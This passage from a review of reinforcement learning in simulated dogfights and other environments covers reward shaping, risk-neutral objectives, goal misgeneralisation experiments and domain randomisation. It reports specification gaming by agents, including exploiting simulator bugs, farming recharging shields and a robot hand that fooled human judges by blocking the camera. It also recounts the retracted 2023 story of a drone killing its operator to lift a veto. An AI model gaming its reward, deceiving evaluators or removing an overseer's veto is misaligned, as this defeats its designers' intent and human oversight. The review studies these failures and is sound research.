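None of the three rewards discourages a head-on near miss. A later version of the control-zone policy penalizes getting too close, but the team added that penalty to stop the aircraft from overshooting an opponent it was chasing. The shooters have no such penalty. Lockheed's agent broke off at 800 feet anyway, and the team suspects this was because it had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten as a training shortcut. A pass that would normally destroy the target then removed only a tenth of its health, so the first exchange couldn't settle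 the fight and position for the next one mattered more. The policy also earned nothing extra for finishing off a damaged opponent, which the team thinks taught it to give away near victories.

The discount factor is another possible cause of aggression. The flying policies used a discount factor of 0.99 at 50 steps a second, which puts about 63 per cent of the total weight on the next two seconds and 92 per cent on the next five. A head-on pass fits into that window. Without a separate reward for good position, a policy with this discount gains little from spending ten seconds working its way behind an opponent.

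Still, the discount probably explains little of what happened in the final, where it was Lockheed's agent that gave up immediate damage for later position. Its selector acted ten times a second. If the published discount of 0.99 applies to the selector, as the team's list of settings indicates, the same 63 per cent of the weight covers ten seconds. Falco also acted about ten times a second, but Heron has not published its discount, so the two-second figure cannot be assumed to apply to it.

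The simulator's builders warn that reward shaping often encourages unintended behaviour, but Lockheed's results show why teams use it despite the risk. A Lockheed selector that was rewarded only for hits and penalised for being hit had 91 more wins than losses against three test opponents. Two versions with extra rewards for pointing at the opponent and staying above the minimum altitude had 119 and 126 more wins than losses, though they also trained from a different mix of starting positions.

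DeMay and colleagues prefer a curriculum, in which the agent first masters an easy version of the task and moves to a harder one each time it wins often enough. Aurora also used one. According to Hussain and colleagues, its agent started directly behind the opponent, then in neutral positions, then in defensive ones, and finally directly in front of the opponent. A good curriculum can make shaping unnecessary, but it would not have removed the head-on attack, which scored well in the unshaped game. The shaped control-zone reward was the part of Lockheed's system that most strongly encouraged orthodox flying.

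### What Heron has disclosed

Brett Darcey, Heron's vice-president, called the agent's reward very simple in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). He said it depended on the angle between the aircraft's nose and the target, the distance to the target, and "some other things built off of that", but he gave no formula. He also said that Heron never told the agent to shoot as the two aircraft met.

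A head-on attack would earn this kind of reward, because an aircraft flying straight at its opponent has a small angle and a shrinking distance, whichever way the opponent is facing. But an aircraft closing from behind would earn it too, and the unspecified "other things" could have favoured either approach. Bell's statement that Falco gave equal weight to its own risk implies that at least one of those things concerned damage received, or the threat of it.

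Darcey attributes the head-on attacks more to the training league. The agents became so good at ordinary manoeuvring that none could hold another in its sights, and many fights ended in draws. Some agents then found that they could win with a head-on shot at the start, and look for another if it failed. Heron kept the agents with the highest win rates, which Darcey says were the ones that attacked head-on.

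Darcey said this is what the team thinks happened, but published no training records to support it. The explanation is plausible, though, and would mean that the league's ranking selected agents separately from the reward. Heron has not said how it counted draws, but if the league ranked agents by the share of fights they won, a draw counted for no more than a loss. An agent that turned many draws into a mixture of wins and losses would then have risen in the ranking, even if its reward penalised being hit.

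The league also influenced which moves by other aircraft Falco was trained to handle. Darcey thought it would do badly if conditions changed to a fight of two against two, because it would act as if its partner were going to make head-on passes, and a human partner would not. The trials did not test this prediction.

### Why expected return can look reckless

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the expected return, which is the average total reward over all the ways a fight might go. This makes the agent risk-neutral, so it has no preference between a certain half point and an even chance of one point or nothing. Such an agent can seem to a pilot to enjoy danger, and the only reason may be that its reward function penalises dying less than the pilot would.

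Take two tactics. The bold one wins 70 per cent of fights and dies in the other 30. The cautious one wins 50 per cent and draws 50. Let a win be worth 1, a draw 0 and a death −c. The expected scores are:

bold = 0.7 − 0.3c

cautious = 0.5

The bold tactic is better than the cautious one when c, the penalty for being destroyed as a fraction of the value of a win, is below two thirds, and worse when c is above that. The simulator's reward sets c to zero, because a destroyed agent scores the same as one in an uneventful draw, so it clearly favours the bold tactic. An air force would set c far above two thirds, and higher still with a pilot on board.

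With equal weights on winning and dying, c is 1, and the cautious tactic wins by 0.5 to 0.4. This is consistent with Bell's remark that Falco would take a 51 per cent chance of a kill, because Falco's alternative at that moment was to stay in an even fight, which is worth about zero, and 0.51 − 0.49 is slightly more than zero. In general, an agent in an even fight should attack when its chance of a kill exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50 per cent when c is 1, and rises to 91 per cent if losing an aircraft is as bad as ten kills are good. So a risk-neutral agent can be very careful if its designers penalise its loss heavily enough. Greco (2026) tests a related choice in simulated F-16 dogfights, comparing rewards in which one side's gain is the other's loss with rewards in which it is not.

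The standard alternative to a risk-neutral objective is conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst fraction α of outcomes instead of all of them. If α is 0.3, only the worst 30 per cent of fights count. These are all deaths for the bold tactic, which gives −c, and all draws for the cautious tactic, which gives 0. The cautious tactic is therefore better for any death penalty c above 0.

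A drawback of this objective is that, in the same example, an agent that runs away from every fight and always draws scores 0 at α = 0.3, the same as the cautious tactic that wins half its fights. Training also becomes harder because most fights don't count towards the score, so the agent has fewer to learn from. Designers can reduce both problems by combining the ordinary average with the average of the worst cases, but they then have to decide how much weight to give each.

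A risk-averse objective also cannot make up for a cost that the score leaves out. If c is zero, as in the simulator's reward, the worst 30 per cent of fights give 0 for both tactics. At α = 0.4 the bold tactic scores higher, 0.25 against 0, because a quarter of its worst fights are now wins. Collisions raise the same problem. If two aircraft can fly through each other unharmed, a near miss doesn't count as a bad outcome, so an agent trained to avoid the worst cases would still have no reason to keep its distance.

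## Surprising strategies reported from other simulations

The dogfight agents' head-on attack comes from a single simulator, but agents in many other simulations have scored well in ways their designers did not intend. Most of the evidence comes from case reports, in which researchers trained an agent and described what it did that surprised them.

### A collection of anecdotes

Dharna and colleagues published 26 such reports in August 2026, as a sequel to an earlier collection about evolutionary algorithms (programs that improve a design by mutation and selection). They took ten from interviews, papers and blog posts. The other sixteen were new and came from the researchers who had done the work. The editors found these researchers by posting a call on social media and in their professional networks, and by writing to people they thought had a suitable story, including some who had already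 told them one.

The call asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and included a sample anecdote to show how surprising a story should be. The editors left out most demonstrations that testers had staged to see whether a model would deceive or manipulate someone. Going back to the people who ran an experiment is a good way to find out whether a story is true, but it also means that the collection includes only runs that surprised someone, were remembered, and appealed to an editor.

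### Hide-and-seek, StarCraft, a fusion reactor and Diplomacy

The best-known case is OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek. Two teams of agents played in a simulated playground with blocks, ramps and walls that they could move and lock in place. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden and seekers for finding them, and the hiders had a head start. The first version of the playground had no edge, so the hiders always won by picking up a wall and running backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

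The agents then developed tactics the researchers had hoped for. Hiders wedged boxes into the entrances of a room and locked them in place, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later the seekers found an unplanned way into the hiders' forts. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" on it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so an agent on top of a box could move it. The hiders also exploited a physics error. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

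Running away would also be a good way to hide outside the simulator if the rules allowed it, but surfing depends on a mistake in the physics and would fail on a real floor. In another case from the collection, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game *Doom*. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation monsters' fireballs from forming. Moving that way has no such effect in the real game, and Ha and Schmidhuber warn that a policy of this kind will look good in the imitation but fail in the original.

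In one of two exploits found in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit, agents learned to pause their attacks so that an enemy's shield could recharge. The designers rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shield, and some enemies have shields that recharge, so agents could earn more by damaging the same shield again. For example, destroying an enemy with 50 points of health and 50 of shield without pausing earns a reward of 100, and each pause that lets the shield recover adds up to 50 more.

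In experiments without this shaped reward, scores rose and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had run outside the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI had taken over the fighting. The collection's editors write that this happened after a fix for the shield exploit, while Jakob Foerster, who supplied the story, places it in the first experiments.

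DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a policy to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place in a real fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the centre's physicists had not thought possible. But it partly used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again, in case something broke. The team removed those coils from the policy's available actions and retrained it, and the new policy also worked.

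The strategy worked on the real reactor, so it was not a simulator artefact like box surfing. But the objective left out wear on the machine, much as the dogfight's scoring left out collisions. The engineers probably didn't write down a rule against straining the coils because all of them would have known not to do it.

Agents can also surprise experts with the amount of risk they accept. Diplodocus, an agent from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players cannot talk. When it played Germany, it built fleets and left its border with France weakly defended. Most French players did not attack, because they did not see a naval Germany as a threat. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, has copied some of the agent's ideas but will not play this opening in full. He suspects that it would improve his average result, but he hates to risk throwing away a game that he would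 otherwise do well in. The opening's average result could also fall once French players learn to attack.

In the dungeon game *NetHack*, one standard task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. A new agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more often than earlier ones, but it did so without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made every monster's appearance change at each step. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. The researchers think their algorithm found this exploit, which earlier ones had missed, because a language model's judgements of progress guided its exploration. A simulator that has never been exploited may therefore only have been used with weaker agents.

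### Military simulators

The clearest military report is *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It describes agents that command a brigade-sized attack. The team built the scenario in both the commercial game *StarCraft II* and OpSim, a military planning tool. The *StarCraft II* version had military symbols on its units and a map divided by a dry riverbed that units could cross at only a few points.

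In early experiments, an agent exploited a flaw that let armoured units cross impassable terrain. The paper does not say which simulator had the flaw. In the *StarCraft II* version, the flaw would have removed one of the main difficulties, crossing the riverbed, for which the agent received ten points. Goecks and colleagues say that such exploits often go undetected during training and are found only by examining the finished policy carefully. Researchers mostly watch the reward during training, and in a benchmark like the StarCraft one, the reward rises whether the agent is solving the problem or avoiding it.

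They also warn that their policies will sacrifice units for a higher final score. They penalised losses, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. The OpSim reward shows how an odd trade-off can arise. It subtracted 1 point for each friendly unit destroyed, and 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between the force and its objective. Spending ten steps 10 kilometres from the objective therefore lowered the score as much as losing a unit, a trade-off few officers would choose deliberately.

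Yet the policy trained on this reward lost an average of only 0.4 units over 100 test battles, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts. It also destroyed 8.4 enemy units instead of 5.4. It fought with its tanks and armoured vehicles and kept its more vulnerable units out of contact. The warning about sacrifice is worth taking seriously, but the paper does not report how often sacrifices happened.

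*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes experiments with a combat simulator that is standard in the US Defense Department. The agents planned highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missile sites and learned to coordinate strike aircraft with jammers and decoys. The report concludes that changing the reward can alter behaviour drastically, "in often unexpected ways", so designers need to make sure the reward captures risk and intent. This is a general lesson from the experiments, much less specific than the Army's example of tanks on impassable ground.

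Zhang and colleagues also note that very few real missions have been flown against air defences, and that virtually all of those succeeded, so a surprising tactic in such a simulator is hard to judge. Go players could try Move 37 in their own games and the physicists could inspect their reactor, but a planner who sees an odd attack succeed against a simulated missile site has almost no record of failed missions to compare it with.

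### Looking for surprises on purpose

Agents that exploit loopholes can help testers find them. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts tested this by planting flaws themselves. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they built a small level in which one wall looked solid but would let a player through. A conventional scripted agent, which followed a precomputed map of walkable routes, never went through it. The reinforcement-learning agent, which earned reward for moving towards its goals, wandered all over the level early in training and then settled on a route through the wall.

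In another level, Bergdahl and colleagues planted five spots where a player would get stuck. The agents ran out of time at all five, which exposed the flaws. This is better evidence than an anecdote, because the researchers knew beforehand how many flaws there were. But the levels were small and the flaws simple, so agents may not expose every flaw in a full combat simulator.

Another way to get new ideas from an agent is to limit what it can do. *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, is meant to make the development of long-range missile tactics more creative, but it restricts the agent to actions that a human could be expected to carry out. This excludes manoeuvres that no pilot could fly, though the agent can still combine flyable ones into a foolish sequence.

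DARPA has run two programmes with similar aims. Gamebreaker, which began in 2020 under Javorsek, used AI to find out what upsets the balance of existing video games, in the hope that the same methods would apply to military simulations. The later SCEPTER programme was designed to generate military plans in fast, simplified simulations and then check the promising ones in more detailed simulators that planners already trust. The second step is sensible because a plan that relies on an error in one simulator should fail in another without that error, but it offers less protection if both simulators leave out the same thing. DARPA's public descriptions focus on the programmes' aims and methods, and give little indication of how many surprising plans survive such a check.

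### Gran Turismo Sophy

By contrast, the designers of Sony's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, tried to include racing's unwritten rules in its reward. Peter Wurman and colleagues described the agent in 2022 in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. Drivers may compete hard, but they may not push each other off the road. This rule is hard to turn into a formula because human stewards decide who is to blame for a collision, and their judgement depends on the circumstances.

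The designers rewarded the agent for progress round the track and for overtaking, and penalised it for leaving the course, hitting walls and colliding with other cars. They penalised every collision, whoever caused it, instead of trying to reproduce the stewards' judgements. They added further penalties for kinds of contact that were likely to be the agent's fault, such as running into the car in front.

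The size of these penalties also affects how the agent races. If the penalty for a collision is smaller than the reward for the place gained by causing it, the agent does better by barging. If the penalty is very large, the agent does best by giving way whenever a rival comes close, and human drivers can take advantage of that. Penalising all contact also punishes the agent for accidents it could not have avoided, which makes it more cautious still. The designers therefore had to look for a balance by training agents and watching them race.

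The first version of Sophy raced a team of top human drivers in July 2021. It was faster in time trials but lost the team event by 86 points to 70. Sophy's developers then changed the rewards slightly, enlarged the network, and improved the training and the mix of opponents. Sophy won the rematch that October by 104 to 52. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the rewards. The result shows that an agent can follow a convention of restraint and still beat experts, if its designers know the convention and keep adjusting the penalties.

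### The 2023 drone story

The most famous military example is a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone lost the chance to score, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

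News outlets around the world repeated the story as the result of a test. On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

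So there was no trained policy, and the story is not evidence about what policies do. Its logic is sound as far as it goes, because an agent rewarded only for destroying targets does lose reward when a strike is vetoed. But for training to produce this result, the simulator would have to include the operator as something the drone could hit, and the operator's death would have to lift the veto without ending the mission. The agent would also have to attack the operator by chance often enough to learn from it.

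Dharna and colleagues include a documented, though much less dramatic, case of an agent misleading its human judges. In an OpenAI experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose those in which it seemed closest to grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Unlike the drone story, this account identifies the task, the source of the reward and the remedy, so a reader can work out why the behaviour was rewarded.

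### What case reports can establish

One well-documented case can prove that a behaviour is possible. The Army's experiments showed that an agent may not respect terrain that the map marks as impassable. A good report also explains the mechanism, so other designers know where to look for similar problems. The evidence is stronger when different methods produce the same trick, such as moving without using the feet. A simulated humanoid trained for variety learned to slide on its hips with its feet in the air, and an evolutionary algorithm had earlier taught a six-legged robot to walk upside down.

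A collection of such cases cannot show how often they occur. The number of published surprises is roughly

published surprises = N × p × r

where N is the number of projects, p is the share that produce a surprising exploit, and r is the share of those exploits that reach publication. Readers see only the product. Suppose the 26 anecdotes came from 10,000 projects. If one exploit in ten reached the collection, p would be 2.6 per cent. If only one in a hundred did, p would be 26 per cent. Nobody knows N or r, so the same 26 stories fit either figure.

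Researchers rarely publish reports of agents behaving as expected, so a reader who has seen only the anecdotes will probably overestimate p. But some exploits also go unreported, because many researchers treat them as ordinary bugs, fix them and move on, and military laboratories may not be free to publish theirs. Dharna and colleagues say that such stories usually circulate by word of mouth. Unexpected behaviour may well be "commonplace", but they go too far in writing that their collection demonstrates this, since a call for surprising stories would have brought some in even if such behaviour were rare.

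Researchers do sometimes publish uneventful results, especially when they have to account for a whole project. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation on agents for wargames, Black (2024) tested a method that splits command between several levels of learned policy and reported that it did not improve performance in initial tests. Such a result would not have suited a call for exciting or worrying anecdotes, but any estimate of how often agents behave strangely has to include it. To measure that rate, researchers would need to decide in advance how many runs to do and what counts as an exploit, and then report every run.

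## Experiments that change the conditions after training

In a controlled experiment, researchers freeze a trained policy, change something about its surroundings, and count how often it still succeeds. Unlike a collection of anecdotes, the results include the runs in which nothing odd happened. A lower success rate can come from lost skill or from goal misgeneralisation, and the rate alone often doesn't show which.

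### Early experiments: new levels and a moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. Hitting an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like and reserve some for testing.

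The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, which in practice meant about two million. It then tested the agents on unseen levels without further training. The table gives the percentage of levels they solved, averaged over five repetitions.

| Training levels | Basic network, training levels | Basic network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
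|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent trained on 100 levels was almost perfect on them but failed a third of the new ones. The test was mild, because the new levels came from the same generator and still had the coin at the right-hand end. An agent could miss the coin only by dying or running out of time, so the failures were losses of skill. The number of levels needed also depends on the task. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved only 87 per cent of new ones, and the gap between training mazes and new ones closed at about 128,000 training mazes. Nobody has published a comparable figure for dogfights.

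Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. This was goal misgeneralisation. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the agents could learn either goal.

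A success rate can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, because even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept going when it missed.

Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in other games. They rewarded one agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. They trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The agent could not have learned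 from the reward whether the designers cared about colour or shape, because the goal in training always had both.

In CoinRun, an agent's critic and its policy learned different wrong goals, so the critic's estimates of future reward did not show what the agent was pursuing. The estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. A policy that matched the critic would have stopped at the wall, but the agent went straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

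### Telling lost skill from a wrong goal

For a recorded trajectory τ, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

A policy counts as misgeneralising if its reward is low and its trajectory is more probable under a competent agent with some goal than under an arbitrary rule. The team checked this in a small grid world. A trajectory that led to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The figure was 0.07 for the trajectory of a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when the starting point moved. Larger environments have too many possible goals and rules to add up, so researchers have to rely on watching how policies behave and running further tests, such as the permeable wall.

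*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition sets no threshold for a "low" reward. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, suggests comparing every score with the score from random actions on the same levels. He tested this on eight games, including CoinRun, with 200 training levels and 100 new ones. On new CoinRun levels, where the coin is worth 10 points, random play averaged 3.28. The trained policies averaged 5.72 when they drew each action from their learned probabilities, but 3.57 when they always took the most probable action, which was statistically no better than random play. Always taking the most probable action also cut the score in Miner from 5.93 to 0.60, about half the random-play score, but it raised the score in Fruitbot.

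These were short training runs, and stochastic and deterministic action selection differ less once a policy strongly prefers one action in each situation. Even so, an engineer who makes a stochastic policy deterministic to get repeatable behaviour may get a much worse policy than the one that passed the tests. Keshari checked the published code of eleven earlier projects that tested on new levels and found that nine did not explicitly choose between the two methods for testing.

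Agents can also perform worse when a task becomes easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simplified versions of old Atari games. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents had learned to use the paddle's position to infer the ball's. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after each shot, the agents played worse. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent had appeared to be using the right information.

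Blüml and colleagues tested several types of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games. Every type scored markedly lower overall, though one, IMPALA, still averaged better than expert humans. In a study with 128 people, players who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes adapted to the variations far better than the agents did, so greater difficulty can't explain most of the agents' decline. The Pong agents lost a cue that their skill depended on, and there is no sign that they had adopted a different goal.

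When a policy pursues the wrong goal, its choices may still follow a pattern. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one or two coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. For each agent, they scored the objects using its choices in three quarters of the pairs, and predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring object in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with the half expected from guessing. Agents kept some preference for the first object they had trained on even after training on a second. A small model with 57 fitted parameters could also predict preferences from the training history alone. It could do this for agents trained in two stages even when the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one stage.

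However, such predictions may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young found that shape generally influenced their agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent strongly preferred the object of the right colour, although both teams trained similar networks in mazes with the same algorithm. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history, so chance differences between training runs remain largely untested.

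### One policy in five aircraft

In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) report a comparable test in simulated long-range air combat with guided missiles. Their policy chooses changes of heading, altitude and speed, and decides when to fire. A conventional flight controller with settings for the particular aircraft then moves the control surfaces to carry out the manoeuvre.

Sun and Tan trained one policy only on the F-16 and another on five types of aircraft. They then froze both policies and had them fly each type against a fixed rule-based opponent, with 960 fights for each combination of policy and aircraft. They repeated the test with the F-16's controller settings in every aircraft. The table gives the percentage of fights each policy won.

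| Policy and controller settings | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on F-16, matching settings | 52.8 | 47.4 | 22.0 | 80.1 | 32.5 |
| Trained on F-16, F-16 settings | 53.1 | 24.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Trained on all five, matching settings | 65.9 | 52.9 | 33.5 | 77.1 | 47.1 |
| Trained on all five, F-16 settings | 65.6 | 35.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 |
| Rule-based program | 31.9 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 44.3 | 8.8 |

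The F-16 policy won an average of 45.5 per cent of fights on the four aircraft it had never flown when the controllers matched the aircraft, and 13.2 per cent when they did not. Most of this loss of skill comes from the controller, which was not learned. The policy can command a sensible turn, but a controller set up for a different aircraft may not be able to carry it out. Training on all five aircraft barely improved results for the F/A-18 and the F-22 when their controllers did not match.

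The averages also hide very large differences. With the wrong controller, the policy trained on the F-16 won about a quarter of its fights in the F-15 and none in the F-22, but with the right controller it did far better in the F-22 than in the F-16. The F-22 was also the rule-based program's best aircraft, so this result probably reflects the strength of the simulated F-22 more than the policy's ability to adapt.

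Sun and Tan caution that they could recover only aggregate results from this older experiment. They present it as evidence about the controllers, not as a comparison of training methods over repeated runs. With 960 fights, chance variation between fights accounts for about three percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the difference between 45.5% and 13.2%. But nobody can now examine individual fights to see how the policy lost, or tell how much a second training run would have changed the smaller differences. The simulator also simplifies radar and missiles and models electronic warfare incompletely.

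### An error of one part in a million

Conditions can also change unintentionally. For example, Pope and colleagues found that a difference of about a millionth between graphics processors could turn a win into a loss.

Small errors can have this effect because each decision affects the next. A slightly different control setting puts the aircraft in a slightly different position, so the policy receives a different observation and responds with another slightly different setting. If the gap grows by 1 per cent per decision, then at 50 decisions a second it grows by 64 per cent every second and a millionfold in 28 seconds. The gun rule can then turn a small difference in aim into a large difference in damage, because a target just outside the one-degree limit takes no damage. The errors would be too small to have this effect if they only added up, since a 300-second fight has 15,000 decisions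 and 15,000 errors of a millionth total only 0.015.

The team's remedy, truncating states to six decimal places and actions to two, removes most such differences before they can grow. Suppose one processor gives a control setting of 0.437182 and the other gives 0.437183. Both become 0.43, so the aircraft receives the same command. Truncation fails if the two values lie on either side of a cutoff. For example, 0.439999 becomes 0.43 but 0.440000 becomes 0.44, a difference 10,000 times larger than the original.

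If the values are spread evenly, truncation should separate them about once in 10,000 times. The policy sets four controls 50 times a second, so this would happen about once every 50 seconds of flight. Truncation should therefore protect most short fights but not all long ones.

Truncation does not seem to have made the agent worse. Over 300 test fights, the version without truncation had 111 more wins than losses. The figure was 98 when the team truncated only the values for the policy selector, and 116 when it also truncated those for the flying policies. These results measure skill, but they do not show how often the two processors agreed after truncation.

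The policy is about equally good on either processor, and its win rate over many fights may hardly change, but a test of one fight may not predict how that fight will go on other hardware. This failure involves neither lost skill nor a wrong goal. Sun and Tan warn of something similar in their own simulator, whose Python and C++ versions may produce different trajectories.

### Domain randomisation

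The main remedy for failures under changed conditions is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator during training. Before each practice run, the training program draws settings such as mass, friction, lighting or delay from ranges that the designers have chosen. Training then maximises the average return over all of them:

average over settings ξ of [return of policy π in a simulator with settings ξ]

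A policy that depends on an exact mass or delay will do badly in many of these runs, so training favours policies that tolerate variation. As *AgentRobustBench* (2026) explains, the hope is that real conditions will be less likely to fall outside the training range. Some versions widen this range as the agent improves.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives typical ranges for domain randomisation, or varying the simulated conditions during training, for racing drones. The designers varied thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10 per cent and mass by up to 5 per cent, and added a control delay of up to 40 milliseconds. The policies then flew real drones without further training. Lockheed's team lists domain randomisation as future work.

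Varying the conditions during training can greatly improve performance when conditions change afterwards. *VLK* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to walk in a simulator with varied lighting and camera positions. It succeeded in 41 per cent of trials when trained without variation, 48 per cent with varied cameras, 87 per cent with varied lighting, and 90 per cent with both. This test favoured varied training, because it varied the same things as the fullest training had. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) reports a harder test with real racing drones. A drone trained without random variation no longer flew through the gates. Policies trained with variations of 10 per cent did better than those trained with 20 or 30 per cent.

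Too much variation is harmful because a policy that has to suit many possible drones is not the best policy for any one of them. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) found the same trade-off with another small drone and recommends varying mass, inertia and thrust by 10 to 20 per cent. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best policy for picking up a banana with a robot arm improved from three successes in ten trials to five as training covered a wider range of positions, then fell to four at the widest range. The drop from five to four could easily be chance, though, and the wider ranges also came with more training examples.

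It is also hard to know in advance what to vary. For the humanoid robot, lighting mattered much more than the camera. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found nearly the opposite for robot arms, which benefited most from varied camera positions and table heights.

Domain randomisation can only vary what the simulator represents. Varying the F-16's mass and drag in the AlphaDogfight simulator would not have taught an agent to avoid collisions if two aircraft could fly through each other. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known mathematical bounds on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomisation assume, at minimum, a finite number of possible actions. An aircraft's controls move continuously, so these bounds do not cover them.

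A policy can also break a safety limit in a world almost identical to its simulators. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which the most rewarding action counts slightly more toward the limit in reality than in training. Training pushes the policy as close to the limit as the simulators allow, leaving no margin for this difference. The example holds however closely the simulators match reality, so a designer who needs a firm limit has to add a margin separately.

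Varied training does not prevent wrong goals either, unless it varies the relevant feature. CoinRun's levels differed in almost everything except the position of the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues spread coins over only the last fifth of each level during training, and the agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

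Other tasks require more exceptions in training before the agent learns the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a simulated mouse that learned to go to the corner where its cheese usually lay. When trained on randomly generated mazes (domain randomisation), it kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of them. In another game, where a dish usually marked the cheese, the mouse learned to go to the cheese when the two were apart in only 1 per cent of training mazes.

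Training maximises the average return, so levels where the wrong goal fails have little effect if they are rare. If the wrong goal fails in a share α of training levels, and returns run from 0 to 1, pursuing it lowers the average return by at most α. When α is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return may never correct the goal.

One alternative is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the training program selects more of those mazes. In the corner game, every version of this method the researchers tested worked when such mazes were 1 per cent of those available. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 exposed the problem, but it relied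 on a separate calculation of the best possible return in each level. In a game with keys and chests, a version that estimated the best possible return from the agent's own best attempts did worse than plain domain randomisation.

(*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies a related idea to small aircraft, training the controller against a learned source of disturbance.)

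Choosing levels by regret works only if the simulator can produce the situations that reveal a policy's failures and the reward is correct in those situations. The AlphaDogfight simulator probably met neither condition for near misses.

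## Experiments that search for failures with a trained opponent

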